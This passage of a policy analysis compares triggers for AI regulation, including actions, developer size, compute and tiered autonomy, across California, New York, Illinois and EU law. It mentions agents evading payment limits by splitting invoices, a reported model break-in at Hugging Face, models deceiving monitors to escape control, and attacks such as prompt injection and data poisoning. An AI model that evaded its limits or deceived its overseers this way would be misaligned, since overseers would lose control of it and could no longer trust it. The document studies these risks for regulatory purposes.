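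Once it had that list, however, it could attach the duties to the actions themselves. A simple script that pays every invoice it receives can lose as much money as an agent, and the same payment limit would protect against both. Nannini and colleagues similarly advise companies to begin with a full list of what an agent does, what data it uses and whom it affects, rather than with a classification of its design. China's three groups of decisions and Singapore's attention to reversible actions also fit this approach.

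Rules about actions would still miss one danger specific to agents. A script that reaches its payment limit stops, but a capable agent may look for another way to complete the task, such as splitting the invoice into smaller payments. This is a good reason to give agents some duties of their own, including tests of whether they try to get around their limits. The Code of Practice already calls for model developers to consider this, but the AI Act does not require a firm that builds an ordinary office agent to run such a test with the tools the firm has attached.

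## Rules triggered by the size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, because the list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than what they build. A company can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon and replace its best model within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms in the United States that build frontier systems.

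Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Research counts if its purpose is to train models on large and varied data to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A bank's spending on software that only detects card fraud would not count. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could pick another sum or count only spending on computing.

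Small start-ups would stay well below a threshold this high. Officials who know little about AI could also follow a company's spending more easily than the details of its training runs. Some of the accounting would still be open to dispute, because a company that uses the same data centre to train models and serve customers would have to decide how much of the bill was for research.

An entity-based law also depends less on defining a "new" model, which is difficult because developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report regularly on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add a serious risk. The company would still have to judge which decisions were important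 enough to report.

### Banks and medicines

US regulators approve medicines one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this suits an industry in which development is slow and a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill riskier. In banking, a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so much financial regulation applies to the institution, and the requirements often depend on its size.

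Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on one system while others look for new ways to attack it. Someone may find a jailbreak, hide instructions on a web page to trick an agent into revealing private data, or plant material in the training data that makes the model malfunction months later. The system stays safe only if its developer keeps watching for such attacks and responding to them.

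The comparison fits models that a developer runs on its own computers, but a model with published weights is more like the pill. The developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, so much depends on how well it tested that model before publishing it. A supervisor could examine how the company makes such decisions, but would still need to know what the model can do.

### Dangers outside any one model

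Some of the dangers that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan would not show up in any test of a model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. The developer might also fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems that keep its research safe, or it might quietly abolish the internal committee meant to catch such problems.

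Other dangers come from combining models. A developer can have hundreds of small models work on parts of a task in parallel, and small models can be very good. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Under a threshold of 10^26 training operations, a hundred copies of a model trained with 10^25 count as one small model. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information.

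A developer might also keep a powerful model to itself and use it to trade on financial markets. The risk would then depend partly on the company's trading strategy, its staff and its other software.

Most of these examples support company-wide duties more than they support a company-based trigger, because a law could impose such duties on any developer that has trained one very large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law could be a sensible intermediate step. A spending trigger makes the most difference for a rich developer that relies on many small models and never trains a large one.

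### Two conditions in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with triggers based on both the model and the company developing it. California's SB 53 came first. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law calls a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

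Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

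Large frontier developers have further duties:

- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model;
- send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

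New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The original act set a $100 million minimum for computing costs and also covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the amendments replaced both provisions with California's language. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same compute and revenue conditions as SB 53 and largely the same duties. It also requires large developers to register with an office in the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and share the cost of running the scheme. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November.

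Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state requires this. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

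| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute condition | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue condition for the strictest duties | More than $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration on 1 January 2027; framework and audit on 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
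| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, only large developers face these penalties. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not risk the fine. The fines are also modest for large developers. For one just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales.

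The strictest duties apply only to developers that meet both conditions. A start-up might raise $3 billion from investors, spend half of it on research and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before it has anything to sell. Under the state laws it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. An established company might earn $2 billion a year from a very efficient model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. If it had never started a larger training run, the state laws would not apply to it at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover the start-up, and would also cover the established company if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

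Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use their most capable models internally before release, and may never release some of them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain why such use can be riskier than public use. Employees may work with versions that rarely refuse a request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software and start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying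 that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code.

When a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem because customers, journalists and independent researchers aren't using the model. The three state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so these models need no public report. Large developers must still cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state quarterly summaries.

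Kwon and Casper, who wrote before Illinois passed its law, find three gaps in this coverage. The first is unclear scope. A developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risks before releasing a model or using it "extensively" internally, but neither California nor New York defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

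The second gap is that an internal model can change faster than the developer's disclosures about it. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on company code and connecting it to other systems. By March the model may be able to do much more. The developer decides which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure, and it might treat each step as too minor to report. The next quarterly summary may reveal the difference, but only if the developer has reassessed the model.

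The third is that officials depend on what companies tell them. They receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check those summaries. Officials will at least be able to use New York's register to see which developers to ask, but it will not list the models those developers use internally.

Illinois narrows the last of these gaps. Its auditors will check whether developers comply with the duty to send summaries of their internal use, and they can ask for the material behind those summaries. But the Illinois law also leaves "extensive" internal use undefined, and the audits will happen only once a year.

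The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act handles the second gap somewhat better because it ties new assessments to events, such as giving a model more tools or more inference compute, though the provider still judges whether a change is material. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers most internal use, since a company that builds a model into a system for its own purposes puts that system into service. But they find that the provider must submit detailed reports on a model's abilities only when it places the model on the market. If the model stays inside the company, officials mainly see a high-level description of the safety procedures.

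### The break-in that California's law missed

An early trial of these rules came when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the incident, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who had proposed the stricter SB 1047, called this a mistake.

The statute's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the result. Two of its four categories require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has high thresholds for casualties and damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and clearly increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and costs less than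 $1 billion will usually fall outside all four.

This gap came from the narrow reporting duty, not from the law's trigger. OpenAI publishes a framework to comply with the Californian law, so its size and its models had already brought it under the rules. A pure spending trigger with the same narrow reporting duty would also have missed the break-in. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the incident. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards".

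The blueprint from ARI, the advocacy group, would count internal use as deployment, so the same safety standards would apply whether or not the model had customers. It would also require quarterly reports on how far each developer has automated its own AI research, including the share of its computing that runs without direct human work and the share of the results that a person examines. These figures could reveal a gradual shift towards automation even if the company never made a decision it regarded as deploying a model. Developers would have four business days to report a major change.

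### Companies that split themselves up

A developer could avoid a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. If the threshold were $1 billion, a company that spends $1.8 billion on research might set up two subsidiaries and charge $900 million to each.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this trick. Banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control. Labour law sometimes treats several firms as one employer if they operate as a single business, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect any attempt at evasion to be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier.

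The state laws already use one of these methods, adding together the revenue of all companies that control one another or have the same owner, so a developer cannot drop below $500 million by moving its sales to a sister company. This works less well for companies that cooperate without common control. A small developer might depend on a giant investor for money, chips and most of its customers, but if the investor's stake does not give it control, the investor's revenue does not count towards the developer's total.

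### Small developers with dangerous models

A developer's size is a poor basis for regulation if a small company can build something very dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large developers may not be adequate once models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer for that situation.

They suggest that a second entity-based law could cover smaller firms building a particular dangerous kind of model if there were few enough of them to manage, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. They also consider having governments restrict who may own or use powerful models, but this would seriously reduce personal liberty and might not work unless other countries did the same. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure against attacks, partly by using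 frontier models for defence. They think large developers would still need their own rules in such a world, because the most advanced systems would continue to pose risks that others did not.

California's SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need additional legislation. For now, the law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below its compute threshold.

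That future may be close for hacking, where the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able by the spring of 2027 to download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. Before then, a law on large developers could still give governments early warning of what such models can do and some time to repair the weaknesses they exploit. But it would not control what people did with the downloaded copies.

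### Frameworks that developers write themselves

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must address but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could probably comply by publishing and following a threshold for "dangerous" so high that none of its models would reach it. New York asks developers to describe their practices "in detail", which makes a vague framework harder to defend but does not prohibit a weak one.

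There is a case for letting developers write the first version. ARI agrees that they have the deepest technical expertise, and officials who do not yet know which tests are reliable could easily require the wrong ones. The state laws also make a large developer's framework enforceable, because breaking it can lead to a penalty.

Fining developers for breaking their own commitments gives them an incentive to promise less. A developer that commits to outside testing before every release risks a fine whenever it skips a test, while one that promises outside testing "where appropriate" faces much less risk. A developer can also weaken its framework later without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

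ARI claims this kind of weakening is already common. It accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety commitments, or finding ways around them, within two years. ARI does not describe the changes, and it campaigns for binding federal standards, so its claim deserves some caution.

OpenAI's decision in 2025 to stop tracking persuasion partly supports the claim. OpenAI's commitment is conditional because a clause lets it relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, but the clause doesn't show that OpenAI has ever done so. For the other leading developers, which ARI's blueprint identifies as Anthropic and Google, the only support for the claim is ARI's own assertion.

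ARI would let private auditors check whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. The Illinois audit also checks only whether the developer follows its framework, so an auditor there could report full compliance by a developer whose framework allowed it to release a dangerous model.

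## Combining capability, generality and autonomy in one set of tiers

California, New York and Illinois reserve their strictest duties for developers that meet one condition about the model and one about the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) would instead combine three properties of the AI system itself: autonomy, generality and intelligence. The institute, a think tank that campaigns against AI that people cannot control, argues that a system that doesn't combine all three can still be a useful tool. A system strong in all three could do most of what a person can, faster and in many copies, and might resist being switched off.

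### Counting the strong properties

Officials would judge whether a system is strong or weak in each property and count the strong ones. The definitions are short:

- Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.
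- Strong generality means that it has a wide scope, performs tasks its developers did not specifically train it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, as does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself several games. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators do not.
- Strong intelligence means that it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 and Siri do not.

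"Intelligence" here is close to capability. "Autonomy" includes agency, because the test is partly what a system is able to do alone.

| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | No strong property | None | None |
| RT1 | One | None | Pass safety audits by national authorities |
| RT2 | Two | Register with the national authority | Win approval for an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
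| RT3 | Three | Win approval for a safety and security plan | Formally prove that the system meets specifications, including controllability, a non-removable off-switch and resistance to misuse |
| RT4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The institute puts AlphaFold in RT1 because it predicts protein shapes better than any person but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 is also in RT1 because it could attempt many kinds of task but did them unreliably. o3 is in RT2 because it was general and answered science questions at an expert level. The institute compares the RT2 duty to the rule for nuclear power plants, which US regulators approve only if a study estimates the yearly risk of a meltdown to be below one in a million.

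RT4 is a backstop that requires no judgment about the three properties and would last until countries agreed to lift it. Its training cap is about twice the size of Grok 4's training run. *Keep the Future Human*, by the institute's president (Aguirre, 2025), gives a rough conversion by which the cap on running speed equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working on one system.

The definitions cover some harmless systems. A chess program that beats every human player counts as strong in intelligence, so national authorities would have to audit it in every country where people could use it. MuZero, which plays games, would be in RT2 with o3, and its developer would need approval for a study of the major harm it might cause.

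Aguirre's essay, a personal statement published a month after the institute's proposal, avoids some of these problems. Its RT1 duties depend on a system's risk and use, so there might be none for a chess program. For RT3, it replaces the formal proof with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Aguirre would also put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it was narrow and took no actions, which a simple count does not allow.

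The essay ties liability to the same three properties, partly because legislators can clarify liability sooner than they can set up a regulator. Companies that build or run a system strong in all three would be strictly liable for its harms, so victims would not have to prove fault. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the bill among themselves. This would help with the many-hands problem that agents create. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable.

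### A late-2026 agent in RT3

The institute's examples stop in early 2025, so anyone placing GPT-6 Astra in a tier has to apply the institute's definitions themselves. Astra is a general-purpose model and is more capable than o3, which the institute counted as strong in intelligence. With tools, Astra found and exploited two unreported flaws in a browser engine, a task that takes many steps. It therefore appears to be strong in all three properties and to belong in RT3.

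Whether the model counts as autonomous without its tools depends on a small difference in wording. The institute asks whether a system "is able to" act without much oversight, and a model that only returns text might not be. Aguirre also counts a system that "can easily be made to" act this way. A short program is enough to do that, so Aguirre's wording would put nearly every frontier model in RT3, including one sold only as a chatbot. The essay acknowledges that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable model may be hard to keep passive. RT2 might then contain few frontier models.

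A system can also reach RT3 before it becomes what Aguirre calls "full" AGI (artificial general intelligence). RT3 requires expert-level work across a broad range of tasks, while full AGI does essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts. Officials could therefore classify Astra without deciding whether it is AGI.

OpenAI could not have met the institute's RT3 duties when it released Astra in September 2026. The duty before deployment requires a mathematical proof about a neural network, which is far beyond what current verification software can do. The duty before training is easier to meet, since a company can write a safety plan and a government can appoint people to review it.

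In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) get around this limit by splitting a robot's controller in two. A large model interprets images and instructions, and a small network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the robot's movement. The verification software analyses only the small network and certifies its choices in most situations. A separate safeguard corrects unsafe choices in the rest. With this arrangement, the robots broke no safety rules in the simulated tests.

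The method works because engineers can state the safety rule in terms of sensor readings, such as "do not move forward if an obstacle is closer than a set distance". Writing an exact rule for whether a general agent is controllable or resists malicious use is much harder, and more powerful verification software would not produce one.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes rapid gains in the size of network this software can handle. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, puts the current limit of one verifier at 68 million nodes and warns that a bug in such a verifier could invalidate the proof. According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), some individual cases contain more information than a given proof system can describe, and extra computing power cannot remove this limit. Proofs of simpler properties are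 still possible.

Formal proof may be more useful for the software around a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends using it to ensure that an agent operates only within approved systems and cannot send data out, and suggests that AI coding agents could make such proofs affordable. The institute also hopes that AI will write provable programs to replace opaque neural networks. Chip makers could also build the off-switch into hardware. Aguirre describes chips that run a model only while an overseer keeps renewing permission.

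Aguirre's softer version of RT3 would not help OpenAI much today. A safety case still has to show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, but nobody has reliable probabilities for the most serious harms. Nuclear engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown partly because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no comparable record for a new model with new tools. RT2 has the same problem, so for now either version would probably work as a ban on deploying frontier agents, and perhaps many chatbots.

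Aguirre might accept that result, since he hopes in the essay that companies will not develop full AGI until they can make it controllable. Legislators who want only proportionate safety rules should know how much the upper tiers would prohibit. The institute has since stated its demands more simply. After the Hugging Face break-in, Aguirre (2026) called in *Statement* for licences that require companies to guarantee controllability before development and again before release. He also demanded a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, but did not mention the tiers or formal proof.

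### Counting against multiplying

Suppose testers could score a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.7 counted as strong. In this invented example, System A scores 0.9 for autonomy, 0.1 for generality and 0.9 for intelligence, like an excellent self-driving car. System B scores 0.6 on all three, like an office assistant that does many kinds of tasks fairly well under some supervision.

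A has two strong properties and goes in RT2. B has none, so it goes in RT0 and has no duties. Multiplying the scores reverses the order:

A: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081

B: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

By this measure, B is more than two and a half times as risky as A. The two rules give different results because they rest on different assumptions about how the properties cause harm.

Counting the properties that reach the cutoff means treating each one as adding no risk below the cutoff and no further risk above it. It also means treating the three properties as equally important. If B's scores all rose from 0.69 to 0.71, its developer would go from having no duties to needing a formal proof, although the system had barely changed. Such jumps are more likely if, as Aguirre thinks, the properties tend to rise together.

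Multiplying the scores for capability, generality and autonomy assumes that each property amplifies the others, so a system with almost no generality would be rated almost safe. This would underrate narrow but dangerous systems, such as the drug-design software that proposed the nerve agent VX. Multiplication also needs scores with a true zero, on which 0.6 means twice as much as 0.3. Existing autonomy scales only rank systems, so a Level 4 system is not necessarily twice as autonomous as a Level 2 system.

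Another option is to set a system's tier by its worst score. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers that determine who may use a system, from anonymous members of the public to vetted organisations. They rate the system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its declared use and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. This suits dangers that can arise from one extreme property alone, but it ignores combinations, even though Toh and Jain write that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a malfunction. A system with middling ratings on all four scales goes in the same tier as one with a single middling rating and three low ones.

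*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a company's agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including whether their actions are reversible and how sensitive their data is. It averages the scores, but any single 3 puts an agent in the top tier. The average hardly matters in practice, because an agent with no 3s is in the bottom tier if every score is 1 and in the middle tier otherwise. Long-term memory scores 3, so an assistant that recommends novels and remembers what its user enjoyed last year would face the framework's most rigorous controls.

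Legislators could set tiers with a grid instead of a formula, writing the intended result into each cell. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do this for their efficacy scale, which combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, reached through people, or physical. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets a 3, the same as one with intermediate powers that works through people. An agent that can only observe gets a 0 in all three settings. But a grid for three properties with five levels each would need 125 cells, and officials would have to defend the result in every one.

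The best rule for combining capability, generality and autonomy depends on the kind of harm. Multiplying them is closer to how the expected harm from accidents grows. In the earlier database example, removing the human reviewer and adding new kinds of work each multiplied that harm. But in deliberate misuse, a person can supply the goal and the plan, so high capability in one dangerous field may be enough to cause serious harm. A single count is unlikely to rank systems correctly for both accidents and misuse.

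### Moving scales and legal certainty

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, object to judging a system once and leaving it in a fixed category. Under their "dimensional governance", organisations would continuously track who makes decisions, how far the process runs without people, and who answers for the results. Categories would remain, but their cutoffs on these scales could be adjusted. Doctors similarly use a body mass index of 25 as the cutoff for "overweight" and 30 for "obese", and lenders change the credit score they require as the economy changes.

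A hospital might buy software that suggests diagnoses and leave the final decision to doctors. If the doctors reject one suggestion in five in the first year but only one in 100 by the third, the software has gained much more influence over patients' treatment, even if it has not changed. A test before sale could not detect this shift. Engin and Hand would have the hospital monitor how often doctors override the software and strengthen oversight when the rate crosses a threshold. However, a low override rate alone does not show whether doctors have stopped thinking about the suggestions or the software is very accurate.

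This flexibility makes the law less certain. Engin and Hand acknowledge that changing rules too quickly creates regulatory uncertainty, and that no standard way exists to measure where a system falls on their scales. The software's maker might also face stricter duties because doctors had changed their behaviour, which it could not have predicted when designing the product. If officials could move the cutoffs too, a company facing a fine could argue that it had no fair warning. Lenders have more freedom to adjust their cutoffs because a new cutoff affects future loans and does not penalise anyone for past ones.

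Engin and Hand would keep categories such as the EU's as a baseline and use their scales within them. That seems more workable, because the law could fix the main duties in advance and use the override rate to set something less drastic, such as how often the hospital must audit the software. Their scales leave out capability and generality, though, so they would be little help in deciding whether a model can provide too much information about biological weapons.

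### Six systems under five triggers

The table applies one version of each trigger to six systems. "Use" means the EU's high-risk rules, and "compute" means the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models. "Developer size" is Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative trigger of $1 billion a year spent on general AI research. "Autonomy" means Level 4 or 5 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. The last column applies the institute's definitions to typical systems of each kind.

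| System | Use | Compute | Developer size | Autonomy | Combined count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's credit scorer | Yes | No | No | If it decides without staff | RT1 |
| Protein-design model | No | No | If its maker is a large AI developer | No | RT1 |
| Self-driving car | Through vehicle law | No | If its maker is a large AI developer | Yes | RT1 or RT2 |
| Consumer agent on a frontier model | For listed uses only | Yes, for the model | Yes, for the model's developer | Yes | RT3 |
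| Frontier model used only by its developer | Usually not | Yes | Yes | If staff let it act alone | RT2 or RT3 |
| Small open-weight agent | For listed uses only | No | Usually not | If its user allows it | RT2, or RT3 at expert level |

The combined count covers all six systems, but it puts the credit scorer and the protein-design model in the same tier because each matches experts at one task. An auditor should check the credit scorer for unlawful discrimination and the protein-design model for help with dangerous proteins, but can't tell from the count which check a system needs. Under Aguirre's version of RT1, the decision would again depend partly on how the system is used. For the protein-design model, a rule aimed at biology would be more precise than any of the five triggers.

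The self-driving car moves from RT1 to RT2 once it drives as well as an expert, so a safer car could face stricter duties than a mediocre one. Its maker could at least produce the numbers that RT2 requires, because minor crashes are common enough to count.

The consumer agent meets several triggers, but they apply to different companies. The compute and developer size triggers apply to the firm that trained the model, while the use and autonomy triggers can also apply to the firm that built the agent. If the second firm adds a payment tool, the count stays at three, and only the duty to prove the system safe could require a new check.

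The institute's approach has a clear advantage over the American state laws for models that are never released. The state laws require no advance approval, whereas the institute would require a developer to get approval before training any model that officials expected to reach RT3, whether or not it planned a release.

The small open-weight agent is the hardest case. Users decide how much autonomy to give it after they download it, when the developer's certificate no longer restricts anyone. The institute would require an approved risk assessment before release, and Aguirre would have officials assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. The developer would then have to show that the agent was acceptably safe without those safeguards.

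## Who enforces the rules, and with what powers and staff

The Future of Life Institute's upper tiers would work only if governments had people who could judge whether a risk assessment for a frontier agent was sound. Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments struggle to pay for such expertise. How much of it a regulator needs depends on what triggers the rules, because the trigger determines how many companies the regulator must watch and what it must find out about them.

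### How many companies, and what to ask them

| Trigger | Whom the regulator watches | What it needs to know | Can it act before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Every provider and deployer in the listed fields | What the product is for, and what customers really do with it | Yes for the provider's documents, seldom for the deployer's conduct |
| Training compute | Perhaps a few dozen developers | Chips, running time and training data | Yes, from about the start of training |
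| Capability | The same developers, and makers of dangerous specialist models | Test results, preferably its own | Yes, if it tests before release |
| Autonomy | Firms that build agents, and customers who set their permissions | Settings and activity logs | Seldom, since a setting can change in minutes |
| Developer size | Five to ten companies in the United States | Company accounts, then whatever the law lets it ask | Yes |

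The gap between the first row and the last is easier to see in dollars. One proposal in Congress would give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, $100 million a year. That is $10 million per company if spread over ten frontier developers, enough for a permanent team at each, but only $100 per company if spread over a million deployers (an invented round number).

Regulators of deployers wait for complaints, investigate a few firms and hope that the penalties deter the rest; none tries to inspect every deployer. Agencies that already police hiring or lending handle much of this enforcement. A rejected applicant can complain about a hiring tool only if someone told her that the employer used one. But a model that a developer uses only internally has no customers to complain about it, so officials have to inspect it themselves.

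A short list of companies also has the drawback that officials would deal with the same few firms year after year. Those firms know more about the technology than the officials do and can offer them better-paid jobs.

### The EU's two levels of enforcement

Under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each member state, enforce the rules for most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

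Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its full powers over those models. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents from a provider. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then tell the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

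Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to providers that withhold information or refuse access as well as those that break the main duties. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, whereas California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

A developer can release a model in the EU without a licence or other prior approval, so the AI Office has to learn of a problem before it can use its strongest powers. It depends on providers' notices and reports, alerts from its scientific panel, and complaints from companies that build on the model.

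Agents complicate the division of labour between national authorities and the AI Office. Suppose that in 2028 a hiring agent sold by a small software firm starts rejecting qualified women. The national authority can examine the firm's documents and logs, but the fault may lie in a frontier model that another company trained, and the authority may have to ask the AI Office to obtain information about that model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such overlaps could delay intervention. They also think the Act's occasional checks leave regulators poorly equipped to oversee agents that act continuously.

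Article 75 removes the overlap for some products. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises both, with some exceptions. The Digital Omnibus strengthened this role. A chatbot sold by the developer of its model therefore has one supervisor, while the small firm's hiring agent still has two. This adds to the AI Office's workload, because the companies that train frontier models sell some of the most widely used AI products, and supervising a product takes different skills from evaluating a model.

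### Incident reports written for systems

A regulator cannot watch every AI system, so it relies on companies to report what goes wrong. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

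That suits an infusion pump, where there is one product, one maker, a patient and a date. Article 55 uses the same term for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but it fits them badly because a model's developer may never hear about an injury that happened three companies down the chain. If the developer does hear, it may be unable to tell whether the model or software someone else added caused the injury.

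Some of the most alarming events at a developer also have hurt nobody by the time the developer finds out about them. Someone may steal a model's weights or discover a jailbreak that works on every product built on the model, or a model in training may deceive the software that monitors it. A definition based on harm leaves these events out or includes them too late to be of much use.

The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this. Developers can choose whether to sign its safety chapter, and those that do agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including theft of its weights, within five days.

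California's law had a similar weakness, which is why it missed the break-in at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), four kinds of event would count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft;
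- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of the model;
- deception by the model to get around its developer's controls, outside a designed evaluation, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four require no harm, and that developers would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. California counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Without that condition, the Hugging Face break-in would plausibly have qualified. Much would depend on how officials interpret "loss of control". An agent that ignores one instruction to stop has, in a small way, escaped control, and if such cases counted, a regulator with a small staff could receive more reports than it could handle.

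### The export letter of June 2026

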